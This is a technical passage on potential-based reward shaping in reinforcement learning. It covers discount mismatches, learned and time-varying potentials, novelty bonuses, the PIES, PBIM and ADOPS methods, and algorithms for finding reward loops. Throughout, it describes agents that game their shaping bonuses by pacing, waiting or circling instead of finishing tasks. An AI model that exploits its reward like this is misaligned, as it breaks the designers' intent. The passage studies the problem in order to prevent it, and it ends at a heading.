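The same comparison gives an exact rule for discounted graphs in which every state can reach every other. F is potential-based if and only if, for each state, all the cycles through it have the same discounted value when repeated forever. If they do, let Φ(s) be minus that value. For an arrow from s to s′, choose a cycle that contains it. Repeating the cycle forever from s is the same as taking the arrow once and then repeating the cycle forever from s′, so −Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′), which rearranges to F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

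With discounting, the zero-sum rule also fails in the other direction, because a bonus whose cycles all sum to zero can still make an agent loop. Parr mentions that people sometimes skip the discount in the shaping formula and use the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose a designer does this in the corridor with larger potentials of 0, 10 and 20, and 0 again at Goal. The bonuses on every round trip then sum to zero.

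At S2, entering Goal earns 10 − 20 = −10. The agent can instead step back to S1 for −10 and return for +10 one step later. At γ = 0.99, this round trip is worth −0.1 and repeating it forever is worth about −5.03, so the agent does better by moving between S1 and S2 forever than by entering Goal. If the shaping term included the discount, repeating the round trip forever from S2 would be worth −20, and the agent would enter Goal.

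### When the discount factors don't match

Skipping the discount is a special case of a more general mistake. Suppose the shaping formula uses one discount factor, γ_F, and the agent uses another, γ. The bonus then splits into two parts:

γ_FΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ_F − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping and does not change which policies are optimal. The last term is an extra reward for each state the agent enters, in proportion to that state's potential. This term rewards the agent for staying where the potential is high if γ_F is larger than γ, as in the corridor with potentials of 0, 10 and 20, and for staying where it is low if γ_F is smaller.

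A common choice of potential shows the second problem. Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal in steps, and let γ_F be 0.99. An agent that stands still at a distance of 20 receives

0.99 × (−20) − (−20) = 0.2

at every step. This looks like an obvious exploit, but it is harmless if the agent also discounts at 0.99. Standing still forever is then worth 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20 in bonuses. Walking to the goal is worth 20 in bonuses as well, because both behaviours start at a potential of −20. The agent that waits collects some of its bonus early, and the bonuses still available to it are worth correspondingly less at the start of the run.

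Adding up the bonuses without discounting gives the two behaviours different totals. Over 1,000 steps, standing still earns 200. Walking to the goal earns 0.99 + 0.01d for a step from distance d, or 21.9 over the 20 steps. Even with a task reward of 100 for arriving, the walk earns only 121.9.

An agent that maximized the undiscounted total would retreat from the goal rather than wait if it had more than about 100 steps left. Moving one unit farther away earns 0.99 less than standing still, but it raises the bonus for standing still by 0.01 on each later step.

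This matters even when the agent discounts correctly. A designer who compares training runs by their total shaped reward would prefer an agent that waits over one that finishes. Comparing runs by the task reward alone avoids the problem.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* finds the same bonus for inaction in its navigation task, where the agent receives it even while turning or bumping into a wall. Raising the potential by a constant, so that it runs from 0 at the farthest point to 1 next to the goal, turns this bonus into a penalty.

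### Potential shaping as a gradient

The name "potential" comes from physics. The energy needed to move between two points against gravity depends only on their heights, and a closed route needs no net energy. Jenner and colleagues make this analogy exact by treating a potential as a landscape over the states, the shaping formula as its gradient (its slope along each arrow), and the return as the sum of slopes along a route.

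With discounting, two routes between the same states have the same total slope only if they have the same number of steps, because each step multiplies the weight of the final potential by γ. Jenner and colleagues therefore compare either finite routes of equal length or endless routes from the same starting state. They call a reward *conservative* if all endless routes from a state have the same total, and prove that the conservative rewards are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials.

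The analogy also suggests a local test. In physics, a force field with a potential has zero curl, so it doesn't tend to push things around in small circles. On a graph, Jenner and colleagues define the curl by comparing the discounted rewards of two-step routes with the same start and end, such as right-then-up and up-then-right on a grid. For potential-based shaping, the difference is always zero. If γ is below 1 and any two arrows out of the same state can be extended to meet after one more step, zero curl everywhere also guarantees that a reward is conservative.

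The three non-goal states of the corridor meet this condition, and the only two routes to compare are S1 to S2 and back, and S1 to S0 and back. Under the old bonus, the first route is worth 1 and the second γ, so the curl is 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 the curl is only 0.01, although the loop is worth about 50. At γ = 1 the curl is zero, although both round trips still earn a point. The local test is therefore a poor measure of how serious a loop is, and without discounting it can miss the loop.

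Another result of Jenner and colleagues is more useful for decomposing a bonus. On any finite graph, every reward splits in exactly one way into the gradient of a potential and a *divergence-free* remainder, in which the rewards on each state's outgoing arrows balance the discounted rewards on its incoming ones.

Without discounting and with equal weight on every arrow, the old bonus on the three non-goal states splits into two parts. The gradient part adds half a point for each step forward and subtracts half a point for each step back. The remainder adds half a point for every step in either direction, so the designer's bonus for progress partly rewarded moving at all. This half point equals the loop's cycle mean.

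### Shaping as a starting guess

Wiewiora explains what a potential does during learning. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, keeps a table of Q-values. Each value Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After receiving a reward r, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards a target, which is r plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state. The error is the difference between the target and Q(s, a).

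Compare two such learners. One receives potential-based bonuses. The other receives none, but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value in state s. Writing Q′ = Q + Φ for the second learner's table, its error is

r + γ max Q′(s′, ·) − Q′(s, a) = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

The right-hand side is the first learner's error, including the bonus. Given the same experiences, the two learners therefore make the same updates, so their tables always differ by exactly Φ(s).

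They also choose actions in the same way if their choices depend only on differences between the Q-values within a state, since Φ(s) adds the same amount to each of those Q-values. Wiewiora points out that this covers nearly all the methods in use, including always taking the action with the highest Q-value, or doing so except for an occasional random action. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) warns against assuming the equivalence for arbitrary learning rules or for neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

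In the repaired corridor, the bonus thus has the same effect as starting the learner with estimates of 0, 1 and 2 for the three states. If these estimates are wrong, experience corrects them. The old bonus, by contrast, gave the agent a new point on every lap, so more experience only confirmed that the loop was worth making.

The equivalence also suggests an ideal potential, V*(s), which is the best return achievable from s in the original task. With this potential, every state in the shaped task has an optimal value of zero. An optimal action has an expected shaped reward of zero and any other action has a negative one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead.

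Designers don't know V* in advance, but they can estimate it. Klassen describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues on a grid where each step gives a reward of -1. Each move goes in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. For the potential, they used minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a second task, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag it collected. The state included which flags the agent already had, so collecting the same flag twice could not raise the potential again.

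### Learning speed and loops in the task

A poor potential can still make learning very slow. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that the theorem concerns where learning should end up and doesn't guarantee how long it takes. Shaping can direct exploration away from the useful parts of the environment, and Wiewiora's result explains how. A learner whose initial Q-values are too low may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach the goal, whereas optimistic values keep this time polynomial in deterministic environments.

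In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that even the ideal potential, V*, can fail in practice. They used it to train Q-learning agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, though they took longer to perform consistently. Agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 did not converge within 100,000 steps.

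This is because, when all Q-values start at Q_init, an action's estimate rises after its first trial only if the shaped reward is larger than (1 − γ)Q_init. If the initial values are too high, each action's estimate falls after it is tried, so the agent has to try them all. If they are too low, the estimate of the first action it happens to try rises, and the agent tends to repeat that action.

Müller and Kudenko correct this by adding a constant, b/(γ − 1), to the potential of every non-terminal state. This adds b to the reward for each step between such states, so a suitable b makes good steps raise the estimates and bad steps lower them. The optimal policy and the designer's ranking of non-terminal states stay the same, but the speed of learning changes. However, terminal states must keep a potential of zero, so the constant can make them all look attractive, or all unattractive, early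 in training.

When the potential varies continuously, no constant added to it gives every step a bonus of the right sign. A positive potential gives a negative bonus for small improvements, and a negative potential gives a positive bonus for small steps backwards. Suppose a bicycle is 1,000 metres from its goal, the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres, and γ = 0.99. Riding away from the goal by less than 10.1 metres in one time step earns a positive bonus. A bicycle covers much less than that in a short time step, so at first the agent gets a positive bonus whichever way it rides. The optimal policy is still to ride to the goal, but the agent has to learn this from small differences between positive bonuses.

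Potential-based shaping also preserves any loop already in the task reward. It changes the returns of all policies from a given state by the same amount, so if circling beats finishing by 40 points before shaping, it still does afterwards. In CoastRunners, adding a potential that rises along the course would not change the difference in return between circling in the lagoon and racing.

For the same reason, a designer cannot repair an old bonus by adding a potential-based one. In the undiscounted corridor, adding any potential-based bonus can change the rewards for single steps, but each round trip between neighbouring states still earns a total of 1. The designer has to remove or change the old bonus, which in a large scheme requires first finding the terms that create the loop.

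## Shaping that changes over time, depends on history or is learned

The 1999 theorem covers potentials that depend only on the state and stay fixed during training. A designer may know which action is best in a state, or may want the bonus to change as the agent learns. Later work extends the theorem to these cases using the same cancellation of potentials. Each extension has a condition, and if the training program violates it, the agent can again gain reward by repeating a loop.

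### Advice about actions

In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan assigned potentials to pairs of a state and an action. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, give the resulting bonus as

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. The bonuses along a run still cancel in pairs, leaving −Φ(s, a) for the first state and action. This remainder now depends on what the agent does, so the shaped value of each action is its true value minus its potential. To rank the actions correctly, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it chooses.

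Suppose the designer of the corridor wants the agent to step forward at S2, and so sets Φ(S2, forward) to 1 and every other potential to 0. At γ = 0.99, entering Goal from S2 is worth 10 in task reward, and stepping back first is worth 9.80. The advice lowers the value of entering Goal to 9 and leaves the value of stepping back at 9.80. An agent that doesn't add the potential back will step away from the goal, return to S2 and face the same choice.

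If this agent keeps learning while it paces, its estimate of the value of stepping back falls, because pacing never reaches the goal. Entering Goal then looks better for a while. The two choices have equal estimated value when the agent turns back at S2 about 82 percent of the time.

Harutyunyan and colleagues describe the same problem for the designer. Without discounting, a potential of 1 on a good action and 0 on everything else gives a bonus of −1 for taking that action. To make the bonus positive, the designer would have to raise the potentials of the actions that follow, which requires knowing where the good action leads.

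### Potentials that change during training

Some programs compute the potential automatically and revise it as the agent learns. One view in the literature was that the potential had to settle before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is unnecessary if the bonus has the form

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The bonuses then sum to minus the potential of the first state at the time the agent was there, whatever it does afterwards. To demonstrate the result, Devlin and Kudenko gave agents random potentials that never settled.

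The condition is that when the agent leaves a state, it loses the potential that the state had on arrival. Suppose a program instead uses the latest potentials for both states. Ignoring discounting, suppose S0 always has a potential of 0, while S1 has a potential of 1 at odd time steps and 0 at even ones. An agent moving back and forth between them, starting in S0, enters S1 at odd steps and earns 1 each time. It leaves at even steps, when the potential of S1 has dropped to 0, so it loses nothing. These are the same rewards that the corridor's original faulty bonus gave. Under Devlin and Kudenko's formula, the agent would lose the 1 it had earned when it left S1.

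The same fault can arise without such an artificial schedule if a state's potential falls while the agent is there and recovers while the agent is away, as some measures of novelty do.

Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values also fails when potentials change over time, because initial Q-values can't reflect later changes in the potential. For a single agent, the difference affects exploration but not the optimal policy. When several agents learn together, shaping doesn't change the Nash equilibria (the outcomes in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy), but it can affect which one they reach.

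### Runs that end

If a run ends after N steps, the cancellation leaves the discounted potential of the last state, γᴺΦ(s_N), which the agent can influence by choosing where to end. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) credits the solution to Grześ (2017), who sets the potential to zero at the last step of every run, whatever state the agent is in.

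For example, suppose the corridor's potentials are 0, 10 and 20 for S0, S1 and S2, and 0 for Goal, with γ = 0.99. Suppose also that the agent has an extra action, "stop", which ends the run in any state. If the program treats stopping as an ordinary step that stays in S2, the bonus for it is 0.99 × 20 − 20 = −0.2. Walking to S2 and stopping then has a return of 19.41, while walking to the goal has a return of 9.80, so the agent stops one step short of the goal. With Grześ's correction, the bonus for stopping at S2 is −20, and the return from walking there and stopping falls to zero.

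A time limit can have the same effect without a stop action. With a limit of 20 steps, an agent can move back and forth between S1 and S2 until time runs out, end in S2 and get a return of 16.36. Each lap earns nothing, so the entire gain comes from the potential the agent still holds at the end.

### Learning a potential from any bonus

It is often easier to write down a bonus than a potential that would produce it. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed letting the agent work out the potential during training. Call the designer's bonus R†. Besides its usual value estimates, the agent learns a second table, Φ(s, a), which predicts the discounted sum of −R† under its current policy. Once this table is accurate, it satisfies, on average,

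Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a), so the formula for action advice reproduces the designer's bonus. The table changes during training, so the method combines action advice with time-varying potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the bonuses cancel to leave −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the table before training. If all its entries start at zero, the agent can act on its shaped values without adding anything back.

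The method was tested on a simplified version of the bicycle problem, in which an agent has 10,000 steps to get from the top left corner of a 20-by-20 grid to the bottom right. The agent gets a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. With a goal reward of 1, the direct route of 38 steps has a discounted return of about 32, while moving right and left forever has a return of about 50. If the agent also gets the bonus for pushing against a wall without moving, pushing right forever at the right-hand edge has a return of 100.

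Each kind of agent trained for 50 runs of 100 episodes. Agents that received the bonus directly took longer to reach the goal as training went on, because they found a positive reward cycle. Agents with the learned potential learned considerably faster than agents without a bonus.

The second test was cart-pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it for up to 10,000 steps. The bonus was 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. With the best discount factor γ for each method, agents balanced the pole over the last tenth of training for an average of 9,982 steps with the learned potential, 9,511 with the direct bonus and 5,115 with neither. With γ = 0.8 for all three, the averages were 8,662, 6,357 and 5,115.

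The direct bonus did fairly well because the goal in cart-pole is to keep the episode going, so a loop can be a good policy. The bonus still changes the optimum, since an agent that holds the pole perfectly upright never earns it.

### Why the learned potential can bring the loop back

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, 2020) showed that the safety argument was wrong. The remainder −Φ₀(s, a) is correct only for the first decision of training. At a later time t, the bonuses still to come sum to −Φₜ(s, a), and by then the table is no longer zero. The agent therefore has to add the current table back to its shaped values.

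In the corridor, suppose R† is the old bonus of 1 for every step forward, γ is 0.99, and the agent has learned to walk to the goal. At S2, the second table contains −1 for stepping forward and −1.97 for stepping back. The shaped value is 11 for entering Goal and 11.77 for stepping back first, so an agent that acts on the shaped values turns back. Adding the table's entries changes these values to 10 and 9.80, so the agent enters Goal.

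The objection seems decisive because it follows from a result that Harutyunyan and colleagues themselves proved. Once the second table is accurate, the shaping reward equals R† on average, so an agent that acts on its shaped values is effectively training on R + R†, with every loop that R† creates. Behboudian and colleagues repeated the grid-world experiment and also found that the method sped up learning. But the absence of a loop after 100 episodes doesn't show that longer training would be safe.

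Their own test used a 2-by-2 grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a limit of 100 steps and γ = 0.3. A "bad expert" gave a bonus of 1 for moves away from the goal. From a cell next to the goal, moving away and back forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, slightly more than entering the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy. Raising their initial rate of random actions from 10 percent to 30 or 50 percent didn't help. Agents that added the current table back found the optimal policy.

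When the expert rewarded moves towards the goal instead, agents with this correction learned more slowly than agents without any advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that positive advice pushes the table's entries further below zero as training proceeds. The agent adds back the latest, most negative entries, although it received its earlier bonuses when the entries were less negative. The correction therefore subtracts more than the bonuses added, which discourages the moves that the expert recommends.

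Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward only, learns Φ separately as before, and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the advice has no effect, so the agent can converge to the optimal policy for the task. PIES converged to that policy with the bad expert's advice. With good advice, it sped up learning only a little on the 2-by-2 grid, and more clearly on the 20-by-20 grid and cart-pole.

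The choice of C matters, and Behboudian and colleagues made it by comparing results for different values. On the small grid, the best value was 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. A designer who can't tell in advance whether the advice is good can't use these results to choose C. An agent can also still follow bad advice around a loop while ξ is high.

### Bonuses for novelty

Novelty bonuses are harder to convert because they depend on the agent's history. In reinforcement learning, *intrinsic motivation* usually means a bonus for exploring. The simplest kind counts the visits n(s) to each state and gives a bonus of α/n(s), where α sets its size. Other kinds reward the agent for reaching situations that a neural network predicts badly. In random network distillation (RND), a widely used example, one network is trained to predict the output of another network with random, fixed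 weights. Its errors tend to be large in unfamiliar situations.

Such bonuses can reward endless wandering. If the agent earns a bonus for bad predictions, a source of pure noise can supply bonuses indefinitely. Forbes and colleagues cite experiments by Burda and colleagues in which an agent became "addicted" to a screen that flashed random images. In a later, longer paper, Forbes and colleagues mention an unintended case in which an agent learning to play Pokémon had a similar problem with the game's animated bushes.

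A search for cycles in the environment graph can miss this kind of wandering. The bonus for a transition changes from one visit to the next, so an arrow has no fixed label. Including the visit counts in the state would fix the labels, but the counts only go up, so the agent would never return to the same state. The graph would then contain no cycles, even if the agent spent the whole run turning left and right.

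A count bonus shrinks with every visit, so it usually causes delay rather than endless circling. Forbes and colleagues work out when the delay pays. Suppose the goal reward is 1 and the agent has visited its current square n times, including the present visit. Waiting there for t steps before moving on is worthwhile if

1 − γᵗ < α/(n + 1) + αγ/(n + 2) + … + αγᵗ⁻¹/(n + t)

The left side is the return lost by reaching the goal later, and the right side is the bonus for waiting. Each further step of waiting earns a smaller bonus relative to the return it loses, so waiting can increase the total return only if the first step does, which requires α/(n + 1) > 1 − γ. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, this never happens. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting increases the return on any square that the agent has visited at most three times.

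Designers often respond by lowering α until the delays stop. Forbes and colleagues point out that this can make the bonus less useful for exploration and generally doesn't guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same.

### Paying the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues' solution, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), gives the agent its novelty bonus as usual until the last step of the run. It then subtracts all the earlier bonuses, scaled up to make up for discounting:

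F′ at the last step = −(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

The discounted bonuses of a complete run therefore sum to zero. At any point during the run, the total of the remaining bonuses and the repayment depends only on what the agent has already collected, so it cannot affect which action is best.

The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's future actions. This holds for visit counts and RND, but not for "empowerment" bonuses, which measure how much the agent's actions influence what happens next. The proof also requires that the run end. Otherwise, an agent could keep wandering and collecting bonuses that are never offset.

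PBIM cancels the bonuses only at the end of a run because an agent that learned immediately that each bonus cancels out would have no reason to explore. But a large penalty at the end can temporarily teach the agent that the states near the end, often including the goal, are bad. A "normalized" version of PBIM therefore subtracts the average bonus at every step, so that the final adjustment is zero on average.

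In the longer paper, Forbes and colleagues generalize the method to any schedule that subtracts each bonus exactly once, and never before the agent has received it. They prove that these schedules cover every potential-based bonus that preserves the optimal policies. With a delay of D steps, the bonus becomes Fₜ − Fₜ₋_D/γᴰ, and the last step subtracts all the bonuses that have not yet been subtracted.

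They tested these schemes on DoorKey, an 8-by-8 grid where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Agents trained for 10 million steps. The table gives the number of training steps before the agent reached the goal reliably, and the average length of a run afterwards.

| Bonus | Training steps, α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Run length | Training steps, α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Run length |
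|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million | 35.9 | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Count bonus, never repaid | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | 2.29 million | 37.1 | did not converge | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, normalized | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, normalized | 1.85 million | 36.8 | 1.19 million | 38.0 |

With the larger bonus, agents learned nearly five times as fast when the bonus was subtracted at the end, with normalization, as when it was never subtracted. But they took 51 steps to reach the goal, while agents whose bonus was subtracted after a ten-step delay took 38. Both schemes preserve the optimal policies in theory, so that guarantee doesn't ensure that training produces a near-optimal policy.

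Forbes and colleagues also used a small cliff-walking task, in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff, and deliberately made the RND bonus distracting. In the first paper, agents with plain RND never reached the goal, while agents with normalized repayment did as well as agents without a bonus. In the longer paper, which reran the task with slightly different settings, the RND agents caught up after about 4,000 episodes, while the agents without a bonus needed about 500. The task is a fair test of whether repayment prevents distraction, but the agents didn't need a novelty bonus to solve it.

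### A harder game

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge requires extensive exploration because an agent that acts at random almost never scores. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that none of the earlier methods improved on plain RND in this game.

In Montezuma's Revenge, repayment at the end failed completely because the scaling made the penalties too large. A run can last 4,500 steps, and at γ = 0.99 the repayment for an early bonus is about 10¹⁹ times as large as the bonus. The agents learned to stand still and never scored a point. In DoorKey, with 640 steps and γ = 0.995, the factor is at most about 25. Repayment after one step worked better in Montezuma's Revenge but still scored significantly below plain RND. PIES did well early on, then got worse as its weight approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered.

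The 2025 method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when it would alter the ranking of actions. The agent keeps separate estimates for the task reward, V_E and Q_E, and for the bonus, V_I. V is the value of continuing with the current policy, and Q_E(s, a) is the task value of taking action a first. ADOPS calculates

Δ = V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s′) − F

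which is the change to the bonus F that would make action a exactly as good overall as the current policy. If a is worse for the task than the current policy, ADOPS reduces the bonus where necessary to keep a slightly worse overall. If a is at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep it at least as good overall.

In the corridor at γ = 0.99, an agent that walks to the goal receives the old bonus of 1 per step forward. At S2, entering Goal is worth 11 in total, while stepping back first is worth 11.77. Stepping back is worse for the task, so ADOPS penalizes it by slightly more than 0.77. This lowers the total value of stepping back to just below 11, so the agent enters Goal instead. ADOPS leaves the bonuses for stepping forward unchanged.

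An agent that already paces between S1 and S2 is a harder case. Its policy has a task value of 0 and a bonus value of 49.75 from S2. ADOPS raises the bonus for entering Goal from 1 to 39.75, which makes entering Goal exactly as good as pacing. To rule out the loop, the proof assumes that the learning algorithm settles only on "stable" policies, which excludes pacing. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state gives a new policy that is at least as good when judged by the old policy's values and strictly better when judged by its own.

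The proof also depends on accurate value estimates. If the agent mistakenly estimates the task value of entering Goal as slightly below 0, ADOPS doesn't raise the bonus, and pacing looks far better than finishing. This could easily happen early in training, before the agent has reached the goal.

Unlike repayment, ADOPS works for runs that never end and for bonuses that depend on future actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored significantly higher than PIES and the repayment methods. Forbes and colleagues report a significant advantage over plain RND (p = 0.038) only for a version that phases in the corrections during training, as the value estimates become more accurate. This evidence is modest because it comes from 20 runs of a single game. The phased version also permits loops early in training.

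### Conditions and remaining loops

The table lists the loops that the added bonus can still create under each scheme.

| Scheme | Condition | Remaining loop risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on actions | The agent adds Φ(s, a) back before choosing | The agent turns back instead of taking the recommended action |
| Time-varying potential | Leaving a state costs the potential it had on arrival, and potentials stay bounded | The agent enters a state when its potential is high and leaves after it drops |
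| Potential in runs that end | The potential is zero at the last step | The agent waits in a high-potential state until time runs out |
| Learned potential (2015) | The agent adds the current table back, which can slow learning | Without this step, the loops in the designer's bonus return |
| PIES | The weight reaches zero while there is still time to learn | The agent loops while the weight is high |
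| Repayment at the end | Every run ends, and bonuses don't depend on future actions | In a run without an end, the agent wanders and never repays |
| Repayment after a delay | The agent repays each bonus in full, and bonuses don't depend on future actions | Any unpaid share of the bonus can still reward a loop |
| ADOPS | Value estimates are accurate, and learning settles only on stable policies | The agent keeps looping because it underrates the way out |

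## Finding profitable cycles in a known graph

Someone who inherits a shaping bonus, rather than deriving it from a potential, has to check it for cycles with positive total reward. In the simplest case, the environment graph is finite, each action leads to one certain next state, and the reward on every edge is known. Standard algorithms can then either find such a cycle or produce a short proof that none exists.

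The following graph has four states and six arrows. Each reward is the total the agent receives, including any bonus.

| Arrow | Reward |
|---|---|
| A → B | 2 |
| B → A | −1 |
| B → C | 1 |
| C → D | 3 |
| D → B | −1 |
| C → A | −4 |

The agent has a choice only at B and C, and the graph has three cycles. A→B→A has a total of 1 and a mean of 0.5. B→C→D→B has a total of 3 and a mean of 1. A→B→C→A has a total of −1. A "cycle" here passes through each of its states only once. Checking these cycles is enough to tell whether any closed route has a positive total, because a longer route splits into such cycles, and if its total is positive, so is that of at least one of them.

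### Why listing the cycles is hopeless

Listing every cycle works when there are three, but the number of cycles can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Suppose an agent walks around a ring of 100 junctions and can take either a left or a right path from each junction to the next. The graph has only 300 states (one for each junction and one for each path) and 400 arrows, but it has 2¹⁰⁰ cycles, or about 10³⁰. A graph with 20 states and an arrow from every state to every other has more than 10¹⁷ cycles.

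The algorithms below avoid this by discarding most routes. If two routes reach the same state in the same number of steps, any continuation of the worse one is also a continuation of the better one, so the algorithms need to keep only the better one.

This shortcut doesn't help find the cycle with the largest total reward. If each arrow earns 1, that cycle is the longest one, and finding it would settle whether some cycle passes through every state exactly once. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which has no known efficient algorithm. But an auditor rarely needs the largest total for a single lap. Because the agent can repeat a lap, the auditor needs to know whether any cycle is positive and which one has the highest mean reward per step.

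### Splitting the graph into components

Two states belong to the same strongly connected component if the agent can get from each to the other. A cycle lies within one component, because each state in the cycle can reach all the others. In the corridor, S0, S1 and S2 form one component and Goal forms another, so no cycle uses the arrow from S2 to Goal.

A state's component is the set of states that it can reach and that can also reach it. We can find it by following the arrows forward from the state, then backward, and keeping the states that appear in both searches. Repeating this for every state would be slow, but classical algorithms based on depth-first search find all the components in time proportional to the size of the graph. *Rigorous computation of expansion in one-dimensional dynamics* (2025), which searches for cycles in a different branch of mathematics, begins by finding the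 components and then treats each one separately.

An auditor can discard every component that the agent cannot reach from a starting state, and every component that is just one state with no arrow to itself. This often leaves little of the graph. The four-state graph is a single component, so this step removes nothing from it. When actions have random outcomes, the auditor uses end components instead.

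### Bellman–Ford with the signs reversed

The Bellman–Ford algorithm, which dates from the 1950s, finds shortest paths in graphs where some arrows have negative lengths. It also detects cycles with a negative total length, which leave no shortest path because each lap makes the path shorter. Reversing the sign of every reward turns positive reward cycles into negative-length cycles, so the algorithm can detect them.

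The algorithm keeps a number d for each state, starting at 0. In each pass, it goes through every arrow once. If an arrow from u to v has reward r and d(u) − r is lower than d(v), the algorithm lowers d(v) to d(u) − r and records u as the predecessor of v.

With the arrows in the order of the table, the passes give:

| Pass | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −5 | −3 | −6 |
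| 2 | −4 | −8 | −6 | −9 |
| 3 | −7 | −11 | −9 | −12 |
| 4 | −10 | −14 | −12 | −15 |

From the second pass on, every number falls by 3 per pass, which is the reward for one lap of the best cycle. In a graph of n states without a positive cycle, the numbers would stop changing within n − 1 passes, because a best route never needs more than n − 1 steps. A change in pass n proves that a positive cycle exists. Tracing the predecessors backward until a state repeats identifies the cycle. B's predecessor is D, D's is C and C's is B, so the cycle is B→C→D→B.

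The predecessors already form this cycle after the first pass. A program that checks them for cycles after each pass can often stop early, since any cycle it finds there is positive. However, the positive cycle that Bellman–Ford finds is not necessarily the one with the highest reward, although it happens to be here.

On a graph with n nodes and m arrows, Bellman–Ford takes O(mn) time, so its running time grows at most in proportion to m times n. According to *An n^(2+o(1)) Time Algorithm for Single-Source Negative Weight Shortest Paths* (Khanna and Song, 2026), this was the best known bound for decades when rewards can be any real numbers. A 2024 algorithm by Fineman was the first to beat it. Khanna and Song brought the time close to n², which is almost optimal for graphs with about n² arrows. In July 2026, Hair, Li and colleagues reached m^(1+o(1)) in *Bellman-Ford in Almost-Linear Time*,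 so for large graphs the time is almost proportional to the number of arrows. These are theoretical results, and Bellman–Ford is far easier to program. When rewards are whole numbers, *Faster Negative-Weight Shortest Paths and Directed Low-Diameter Decompositions* (2025) gives another nearly linear algorithm, which returns a negative cycle if there is one.

### A certificate that no loop pays

A positive cycle is easy to verify, because anyone can add up its rewards. The absence of one seems harder to demonstrate, since there may be 10³⁰ cycles to rule out. But a single number for each state is enough:

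*No cycle has a positive total if and only if there is a potential Φ such that r(u, v) ≤ Φ(u) − Φ(v) for every arrow from u to v.*

If such a Φ exists, we can add up the inequality over the arrows of any cycle. The potentials on the right-hand side cancel, as they do in shaping, so the total reward of the cycle is at most zero.

Now suppose that no cycle is positive. Let Φ(u) be the highest total reward of any route that starts at u, counting the empty route as 0. Φ(u) is finite because removing a cycle from a route never lowers its total, so only the finitely many routes without repeated states matter. Taking the arrow from u to v and then the best route from v earns r(u, v) + Φ(v). The best route from u earns at least as much, so Φ(u) ≥ r(u, v) + Φ(v), which is the required inequality.

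Checking a certificate takes one subtraction and one comparison per arrow, and doesn't require trusting the program that found it. Bellman–Ford produces a certificate without extra work. If its values d stop changing, then d(v) ≤ d(u) − r(u, v) for every arrow, so d is a valid Φ.

The certificate is the same kind of object that makes shaping safe. Moving everything to one side gives

r(u, v) + Φ(v) − Φ(u) ≤ 0

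The left side is the reward after potential-based shaping with γ = 1. A reward function therefore has no positive cycles exactly when adding some potential-based bonus would make every reward zero or negative. Jenner and colleagues treat potential shaping as a gradient. In their terms, a reward function has no positive cycles if it is less than or equal to some gradient on every arrow, whereas a potential-based bonus must equal a gradient on every arrow.

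Without discounting, potential-based shaping leaves every cycle sum unchanged because of the same cancellation. The shortest-path algorithms depend on this. Hair and colleagues can safely use potentials to make negative arrows non-negative because every path between the same two states shifts by the same amount. For an auditor, this means a potential-based bonus can neither create a positive cycle nor hide an existing one.

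### Karp's algorithm

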